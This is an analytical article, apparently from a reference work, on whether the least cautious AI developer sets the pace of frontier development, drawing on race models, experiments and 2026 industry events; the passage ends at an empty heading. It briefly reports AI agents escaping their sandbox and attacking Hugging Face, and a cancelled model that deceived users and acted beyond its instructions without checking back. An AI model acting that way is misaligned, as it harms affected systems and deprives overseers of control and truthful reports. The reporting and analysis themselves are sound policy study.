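# Does the Least Cautious Competitor Set the Pace? Differing Risk Tolerance in AI Development

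## The argument and its premises

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems differ in how much care they take. A common argument in AI policy holds that competition favours the least careful, so more careful companies must lower their standards or drop out. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a version of this argument. It is the voluntary framework that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, uses to manage catastrophic risks. If one developer paused to put protections in place while others pressed on, the company wrote in February, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more responsible companies would no longer be able to study how to make AI safe. Anthropic gave this as its reason for no longer promising to take certain precautions regardless of what its rivals did. It added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked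 likely enough to prepare for.

### Competition, delay and shared catastrophe

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known, and Meta and several Chinese companies are behind them by varying amounts. These companies compete for customers, researchers, chips and investment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the AI buildout is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to it.

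The prize may be larger than market share. Frontier models now do part of the work of building their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes a drastic acceleration since about the summer to this feedback. If each model speeds up work on the next, a small early advantage can grow instead of fading, and coming second may be worth little. Governments also see a military and geopolitical prize in the technology.

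Precautions can slow a developer down. Before it trains or releases a model, a careful company tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It builds filters to block such uses, guards the model's trained parameters against theft, and looks for signs that the model deceives people or ignores its instructions. This work occupies researchers and computers that could otherwise be making the model more capable, and some of it must finish before the next step can start. A developer's safety delay is the extra time it takes to reach a given capability because of its precautions. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic put off the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model reliably do what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused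 For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Most industrial accidents hurt the company that causes them more than they hurt its rivals. A carmaker with faulty brakes loses customers to carmakers with good ones, so it has some commercial reason to be careful. The worst AI accidents might instead be shared catastrophes, which harm every competitor regardless of who caused them. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents escaped their intended environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds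 of billions of dollars in damage. Every AI company would suffer from that, including those that had been careful. A careful developer therefore loses time to its own precautions and is still exposed to accidents caused by less careful rivals.

### Five steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Competitors differ in caution.
2. Caution costs speed.
3. Speed decides who leads.
4. Those who fall behind must match their less cautious rivals, lowering their own precautions to the same level, or leave the race.
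5. So the least cautious competitor sets the pace for all.

The last step is the conclusion, and it is only as good as the four before it.

Competitors might not differ much in risk tolerance, the chance of disaster an actor will accept for a given gain. Risk tolerance is a preference, and two developers with the same preference can still behave differently because one thinks the danger is smaller. In that case, good evidence could bring them together. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic that year, raises the suspicion that a company justifying its own speed by distrusting its rivals has a reason to keep distrusting them, even as they come to share many of its concerns. A mistaken belief about rivals might also be hard to correct. If each developer wrongly believes that the others are more reckless, each may race as if it were true, so the first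 premise can be false without anyone slowing down.

Caution might also take little time. Some safety work can proceed alongside other work, and some of it improves the product. When it announced its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not remain true for more capable models. For instance, the research organisation RAND considers the strictest security standard for model parameters impossible to meet at present. Even a developer that is delayed can stay ahead if its lead is long enough. A developer's lead is how much sooner it would reach a given capability than a rival if neither took precautions, so a developer with a four-month lead would still be first after a six-week safety delay.

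The third premise fails if computing power, money, talent, or customers' trust, rather than hurry, decides who is in front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the race to the bottom "very real" but argues that caution attracts people too. Amodei recalls that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that after they were asked to tell the companies they had turned down why, those companies became much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's recollection of the company's own hiring, without figures, and a company can win recruits without reaching the next capability first. Still, if the effect is as strong as Amodei believes, speed and caution are less opposed than the argument requires.

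Companies that fall behind may have choices besides matching their rivals and leaving. A company in second or third place can go on selling to customers who value its care. A government can impose a limit that binds every competitor at once. Careful companies might even influence less careful ones. A forum post of June 2026, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, predicts that if Anthropic stopped capabilities work for three months and let outsiders verify it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure to follow, and slower rivals could not catch up much in that time. One reply put the chance of a worldwide pause very low and pointed out that a company can make such a move only once.

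### Two meanings of "setting the pace"

The conclusion is ambiguous even if all four premises hold. "Setting the pace" can mean determining how fast the most capable models advance or how much risk everyone is exposed to. One competitor may determine both, but not necessarily.

Suppose a careful developer reaches a dangerous capability in month 12, with a 1% chance of causing a shared catastrophe. A slow and careless follower reaches it in month 20, with a 10% chance. The careful developer sets the pace at the frontier, since it is eight months ahead and has no reason to match anybody, but the follower accounts for nearly all the risk. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or about 10.9%. That total would fall only to 10% if the careful developer eliminated its own risk entirely, but to about 2% if the follower became as careful as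 the leader.

In this example, the least cautious competitor dominates the total risk even though nobody raced or lowered their standards. This requires only that competitors differ in caution, that the least cautious one eventually develops the AI, and that the catastrophe is shared. If the premises about speed and matching also hold, the careful developer may become careless too. The example leaves out how the leader might use its eight-month lead. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, a head start could reduce the follower's 10% risk.

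Anthropic's policy shifts between the two meanings in a single passage, which begins with the overall level of risk, which depends on many developers, and ends with who would set the pace after a careful developer paused. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark focus more on position. They argue that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe, and that a pause by one lab alone would change the front-runner without starting the wider deliberation they want.

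### Identical rivals can race too

An ordinary race to the bottom needs no reckless competitor, although people often use the term for all of this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two identical players who must each decide when to deploy a powerful AI system that could ruin them both. A simplified version of the argument uses three quantities: the prize *V* for deploying first, the chance *q* that deployment ends in catastrophe, and the loss *D* that each player then suffers. Assume that only the first deployment counts. A player who goes first expects (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*. A player who lets the rival go first expects −*qD*, because they get no prize but face the same risk. The difference is (1 − *q*)*V*, which is positive however large *D* is. The expected loss is the same either way, so two equally cautious players both hurry to deploy.

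That result assumes that the rival will deploy. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the choice before a race has begun, reach a different conclusion. They find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

If the rival is more careless, with a chance of catastrophe *r* higher than *q*, going first is better for the careful player than going second by (1 − *q*)*V* + (*r* − *q*)*D*. The catastrophe no longer cancels, so it gives the careful player a further reason to go first, which is stronger when the disaster would be worse or the gap in caution is wider. Identical rivals lack this motive. Zarkesh describes a very similar one at Anthropic, where confidence in the company's intentions created a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead.

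Some experimental evidence suggests that people race even when they are not especially willing to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between a safe and an unsafe step in each round. The unsafe step moved a player 1.5 times as far and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback at the end. Across 338 participants, a separate measure of risk preference did not predict who chose the unsafe step, but the rival's previous move did. Players tended to respond to an unsafe step with one of their own. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, though that result held in only some versions of the analysis. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and players risked only their own winnings, which is very different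 from risking a shared catastrophe. Still, the results make it harder to assume that a reckless competitor must be responsible wherever standards slip.

If one reckless company creates the pressure, restraining or replacing that company should let the others take more care. But if the pressure would be the same among identical companies, another will behave just as badly.

### Who relies on the argument, and who disputes it

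People draw opposite conclusions from the argument, and some use it as a reason to continue AI development. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied it to countries, saying that America cannot pause because China will not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Others use the argument to call for everyone to slow down together. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their case is that no single company or country can slow things down alone. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if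 it needs to, but cannot do the job by itself. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called coordinated pacing likely the only mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe.

The critics dispute different steps of the argument. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic's pessimism about its rivals is justified. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, sees little difference between the company and OpenAI. Axios quoted him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The June forum post denies that a careful developer that stops will necessarily be overtaken.

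Several critics accept much of the argument but reject how careful developers act on it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) objects to the plan of racing ahead and then spending the lead on safety, because the lead will probably be less than a month. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), is unsure whether building a dangerous technology more safely than the competition is moral, but insists that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. The group therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, trying hard to negotiate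 an international deal, and resuming, slowly, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

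## What it means for competitors to differ in caution

One AI developer will release a system that another would hold back. The one that goes ahead may value the prize more, think the danger is smaller, stand to bear less of the loss, or be behind its rival. The first premise of the argument is usually taken to make the stronger claim that each developer has its own settled appetite for risk, which the difference in behavior alone doesn't establish.

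### Four reasons to go ahead

A small calculation, with the same prize *V*, chance of catastrophe *q* and loss *D* as before, helps separate these reasons. Suppose this time that a developer loses nothing by holding back and faces no risk if it does. Deploying is then worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*V* > *qD*, or equivalently when *q* < *V*/(*V* + *D*). A developer that considers the disaster nine times as bad as the prize is good will accept a risk of up to 10%.

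If that developer valued the prize twice as much, its limit would rise to 18%. This is a difference in risk tolerance, and it can lead people who roughly agree about the danger to make opposite choices. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) concerns a leading researcher at the company who gave that estimate after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. Risk tolerance may not fully explain their different choices, since the two might also have disagreed about how much good a person can do by staying. Still, more evidence of danger would do little to reconcile people who already agree about it. An agreement to share the gains from AI might do more, because less would depend on coming first.

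Others go ahead because they think the risk is low. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and now has his own company, AMI Labs, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blames the recent incidents with rogue AI agents on badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and considers the incidents totally preventable. Evidence could change that view, since his explanation would look much weaker if agents kept escaping from well-designed sandboxes.

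But evidence can take a long time to settle such a disagreement. Hinton and Bengio worked on the same technology as LeCun, yet both are deeply concerned. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper about whether countries would agree to stop short of superintelligence, cites data from more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. If every developer would stop at a 10% risk and took its estimate from a researcher picked at random, half the developers or somewhat more would go ahead and the rest would stop.

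A developer may also expect others to suffer most of the harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the immediate victim was another company. In the calculation above, a developer that expects to bear only a third of the loss will accept a 25% risk instead of 10%, with the same beliefs and preferences. The natural remedy is liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. Forlini notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the Hugging Face incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

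Finally, a developer that is behind may lose a lot by holding back. If it would lose an amount *L* by stopping, its limit rises to (*V* + *L*)/(*V* + *D*). When *L* is as large as the prize, the developer in the example will accept a 20% risk, twice as much as before. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a similar effect for countries. Each country has a level of catastrophic risk above which its best response is to pause, and that level varies with the capability gap between them.

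Something like this may be happening in the industry. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown, while proponents of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were far less keen. Many open-weight developers are behind the frontier and need to catch up, though they also have other reasons to object. Better evidence and liability would not remove the pressure on a developer that is behind, but a common rule could, because it would also hold back its rivals.

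These reasons are hard to tell apart from the outside. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers depend on, called the safety worries "made up". Huang may sincerely believe that, but a slowdown would also hurt Nvidia's sales. Similar doubts apply to companies that sound cautious. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the two companies stand to gain from their warnings, and a slowdown could suit companies that are already in front. A developer's behavior when its position changes would be better evidence than its statements. If it becomes more careful after taking the lead, its earlier haste probably came from being behind.

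### The unilateralist's curse

Even when competitors all have the same goals, differences in belief can make one of them the least cautious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can launch a project without the others' consent. Each estimates the project's value with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

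Suppose the project is actually harmful, and each actor independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. All *N* actors hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 10%, that chance is 41% for five actors and 79% for fifteen. Nobody here is reckless or selfish, and the average estimate may be about right, but the project goes ahead if even the most optimistic actor alone judges it safe.

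Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Under the curse, the least cautious competitor may differ from one project to the next. If errors are independent, an actor who is too optimistic about one project may be sensible about another, and nobody can identify the mistaken actor in advance. Removing one of the five actors at random would lower the chance of a mistake only from 41% to 34%, while requiring a majority to approve the project would lower it to less than 1%. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any group in which one member can block a decision, so the curse can also work against caution. If a pause needed the agreement of five developers,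 and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, at least one would refuse 41% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on developers judging independently. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If they always made the same ones, the chance that at least one went ahead would stay at 10% however many there were. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be 25% for five developers and 45% for fifteen. Shared mistakes also make agreement among developers less reassuring. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that when most people follow the same guru, their majority does not reflect many separate judgements. A majority vote therefore offers little protection against a mistake that all the developers share.

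Actors can also learn from one another's restraint. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another forum post, observes that an actor's decision to launch matters only if nobody else launches. In that case the others have presumably judged the project harmful, which is a good reason to distrust one's own favourable impression. But if everybody reasoned this way, nobody would launch, and their restraint would no longer be evidence that the project is harmful. The post finds an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no actor has a reason to abandon, in which actors with a favourable impression launch only some of the time.

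In the post's example, fifteen actors each have a 75% chance of judging a project correctly, and each wants to proceed if the project is more likely good than bad. If they learn from one another's restraint, an actor with a favourable impression goes ahead about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, the chance that somebody launches a harmful project is then about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone simply trusted their own impression. There is also an 18% chance that nobody launches a good project. Learning from restraint is therefore much better than ignoring it, but deciding together by majority vote would be much better still, reducing both errors to less than 2%.

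Bostrom and colleagues suggest this kind of reasoning themselves but doubt that people can usually manage it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful, citing research in which firms bid very rationally in federal auctions, where the highest bidder risks being the one who has most overestimated the value. AI developers have a harder problem because they do not share a single goal. A rival that holds back may have seen a danger, or it may have run short of chips or money. Its restraint also leaves more of the market to anyone who continues.

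In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks that institutions usually contain the unilateralist's curse. He points out that a chemist can reasonably send a doubtful molecule on to the next stage of drug development, because later stages exist largely to find side effects. The curse matters most where society lacks such protection, which tends to be the case for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong named future AI as an example of all three. Regulation has grown since then, so how far the curse still applies to AI depends partly on how well the new rules work.

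### Risk preferences in an experimental race

In the unilateralist's curse, actors differ only in what they believe. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han instead tested whether people who are generally willing to take risks are the ones who cut corners. Each participant first chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units of experimental currency to an even chance of 2 or 70. Participants then raced in pairs, each representing a company.

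In each round, a Safe move took a player 1 step forward and an Unsafe move took them 1.5. Players earned 1 unit each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

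The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round faced the maximum chance, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half of it. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

These rules made caution much more valuable in groups with a higher maximum risk. Over nine rounds, the average game length, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect slightly more, about 61 each, if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

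The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe moves was about 56% in both groups. They also expected the choice of gamble to predict Unsafe play. After the early results differed from their model, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more than in the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that accounted for participants' backgrounds and the link between the two players in each pair.

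The findings about the rival's last move and about falling behind came from exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han did after their predictions had failed. In the main regressions, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 to 2.4. But in another model that let each pair have its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the association was less than half as strong and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

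The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant when the analysis included players' first moves (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when it left them out (*p* = 0.113). But among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were further ahead were more likely to play it again. One possible reason is that habitual Unsafe players tend to get ahead, since each Unsafe move takes them further.

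### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time.

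Most of the models behaved much more uniformly than people did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. The human participants displayed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into just three, all mostly safe. GPT-5-nano could reasonably be called a cautious player in this game, but no single description fits the humans.

The researchers also told some models what attitude to risk to take. Moving from the most cautious of six descriptions to the least cautious raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among humans, the correlation between choice of gamble and Unsafe play was almost zero (−0.015). The two results measure different things, because the models were given an instruction while people brought their own preferences. But they show that a player's behaviour can be very consistent under one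 set of instructions and very different under another.

These results are exploratory, and a model may choose a move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also sometimes changed when the researchers described the same game differently. A model's rate of Unsafe play is therefore a poor guide to how cautiously it would behave elsewhere, and an even poorer guide to how cautious its developer is.

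### Whether caution is a fixed trait

The human results are evidence against the idea that reckless people race and careful people hold back, but people may still have lasting differences in caution. A single choice among six gambles, worth at most £1.40, is a crude measure and could easily miss a real trait. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, although this result was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. Pham and colleagues found that groups with different patterns of play differed in their choice of gamble, even though that choice did not predict how often people chose Unsafe overall.

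Companies may be more consistent in their caution than participants in a 20-minute experiment. They have written policies, long-serving leaders and staff who may have joined because of the company's attitude to safety. But companies react to rivals more deliberately than the participants could, and over years instead of minutes. The experiment gives some reason to expect a developer's caution to vary with what its rivals do, but the record of real developers is better evidence of how much.

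The stakes were also much lower, and someone who will take a 90% risk with £2 might be much more careful with a company or other people's lives. But a player who stayed safe and lost the race kept their earnings whatever happened to the winner, so holding back was safer in the experiment than in a race that could end in a shared catastrophe.

Every participant had a rival, and all three groups faced the same amount of competition. The experiment can suggest how people respond to one another within a race, but it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because no group developed the technology alone.

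## How much time caution costs, and when a lead covers it

When a careful developer is ahead, a less cautious rival reaches a capability first only if the careful developer's extra safety delay is longer than its lead. Even a careless company usually does some testing, so the extra delay is the difference between the two developers' delays. If the careful developer spends three months on precautions and its rival spends one, the extra delay is two months, and a four-month lead covers it.

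The lead may not last, though. If the careful developer loses *d* months with every model generation, a lead of *L* months shrinks to *L* − *nd* after *n* generations. A developer that starts four months ahead and loses two months each time is ahead after one generation, level after two, and two months behind after three. Any recurring delay eventually uses up a lead that does not grow, although at one week per generation a four-month lead would last about seventeen generations.

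This calculation assumes that each delay holds up the start of the next model. If the developer instead begins training its next model while still testing the last one, each release comes two months later than it could have, but the delays don't add up, and the developer stays two months ahead indefinitely. But if each model helps to build the next, a delay can set the developer back by more than its own length, because that help also arrives late.

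### A race in which safety costs speed

The rival's precautions may also change. A rival that is slightly behind can cut them to catch up, and the leader may then cut its own to stay in front. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far these cuts would go.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. With probability *s*, the winner's AI works and the winner gets 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

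The parameter *µ* sets how much capability matters relative to cutting safety. Abandoning every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That will seldom change the winner if capabilities range over ten points, but it nearly always can if they range over a tenth of a point.

Suppose first that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team leads the second by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. Its AI's chance of working would then be less than *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth less than *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains by undercutting the leader only if *s* − *Δ* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *Δ*/*e*. The leader can choose any safety level up to *Δ*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to undercut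 it.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.3 lowers that chance to 40%, and a gap of 0.5 or more allows complete safety. The second team has less to gain from recklessness when the gap is large, because it would have to give up so much safety to win that its victory would probably be a disaster.

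Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their calculation of the leader's safety uses only the second team's enmity, *e*. If teams differed, a leader that hardly minded losing would still have to limit its safety to *Δ*/*e*, even if the second team minded a lot. A less cautious rival can therefore lower the leader's standards without overtaking it.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

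Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *se*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

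For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability (*µ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk decreases down each column as capability becomes more important relative to cutting corners. It also tends to increase from left to right, as teams know more about capabilities. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether the race is close, so it chooses its precautions for an average race. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be weaker still. When teams know everyone's capability, even a very capable winner cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind.

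More information sometimes lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability, 42% when they also know each other's, and zero when they know neither. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With an enmity of 1, a *µ* of 2 and every team's capability known to all, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

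AI developers are probably closest to the case of full information, because they release models that their rivals can test. They also tend to be close together, with only a few months between the American companies. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says those companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The race model predicts the least safety under these conditions, but its percentages are not forecasts for the industry, since nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for AI. It also assumes that there is a single winner and that every precaution lowers a team's score by a fixed amount, whereas actual precautions vary a great deal in how much time they take.

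### What Anthropic's delays cost

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is a useful test because outsiders have estimated its effect. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay and that it does not affect the models already on sale. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects.

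A precaution that held up one stage of work for six weeks seems to have delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by less than a week, so it may use up only a small part of a lead of a few months. Lifland reports a median delay of only 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low.

This is likely because the rest of the research continued. While a training run is on hold, researchers can keep improving their methods and testing them on a smaller scale, so the run starts from a better point. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and therefore prefers to restrict the use of new models inside the company rather than delay training.

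The estimate covers only the postponed training run. Moving 100 skilled people away from capabilities work could easily cause a longer delay than the postponement, depending on how long they stay away and how much of their work AI can do. Customers may also have to wait the full six weeks for the next model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later. The delay could therefore hurt Anthropic more in the market than in the race to build the most capable AI.

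### Waiting before using a new model for research

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Because this delays the use of one model to improve the next, a short wait can matter more than a longer pause in training. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days as a rule for the whole industry.

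The AI Futures Project estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which comes later. The first two rows below are the AI Futures Project's median estimates, and the third is Gould and Bostock's.

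| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure to different milestones. Every new model has to wait again, and each wait also delays the help that model would have given with the next one, so the total delay grows with the distance to the milestone. The estimates also assume waits of different lengths. If the lower end of the AI Futures Project's range for white-collar work, 3.5 months (about 106 days), corresponds to a 60-day wait, then Gould and Bostock's figure for superintelligence is only about three weeks longer. The results are therefore quite consistent, but this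 is weak confirmation because both come from the same forecasting model.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is not much longer because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) did a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that no progress took place during each wait and that six more generations of Claude would bring AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37. Häggström considered even 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

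All these figures are very uncertain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the AI Futures Project's model, assumes that AI gets better much more slowly at judging whether a good test result reflects real value, a task that is hard to check. That one change delays the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is four times the longest delay in the table. The AI Futures Project's estimates for the longer wait also assume that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, assumptions the project itself considers generous.

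Still, the estimates are precise enough for a rough comparison with the leads Amodei describes. A 14-day wait would set a developer back two to five weeks by the time of these milestones, which a lead of a few months would cover. A 60- to 90-day wait would set it back two to five months. If the developer waited alone, a delay that long could easily put it behind its American rivals, though probably not behind Chinese developers 6 to 12 months back. This may help explain why Anthropic has adopted only the shorter wait. Häggström objects that a developer on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

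### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In a different case of caution, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

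OpenAI still had new models to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, followed by two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Observers had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation delayed an improved Astra model by at most about two months.

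The safety delay may have been shorter than that. If OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it lost some sales of an intermediate model but didn't delay the next one. If GPT-6.2 Astra came out later because OpenAI had to fix its predecessor's faults, the company lost the time that took. The release dates fit both possibilities and don't show how much revenue OpenAI lost.

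A test before release takes little time when the model passes. Suppose one model in five fails, and each failure takes two months to correct. The average delay is then 0.4 months per generation, so a four-month lead would last about ten generations even if every delay held up the next model. But a developer with two failures in a row would lose its whole lead over a rival that released faulty models without correcting them.

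### Precautions that improve the product

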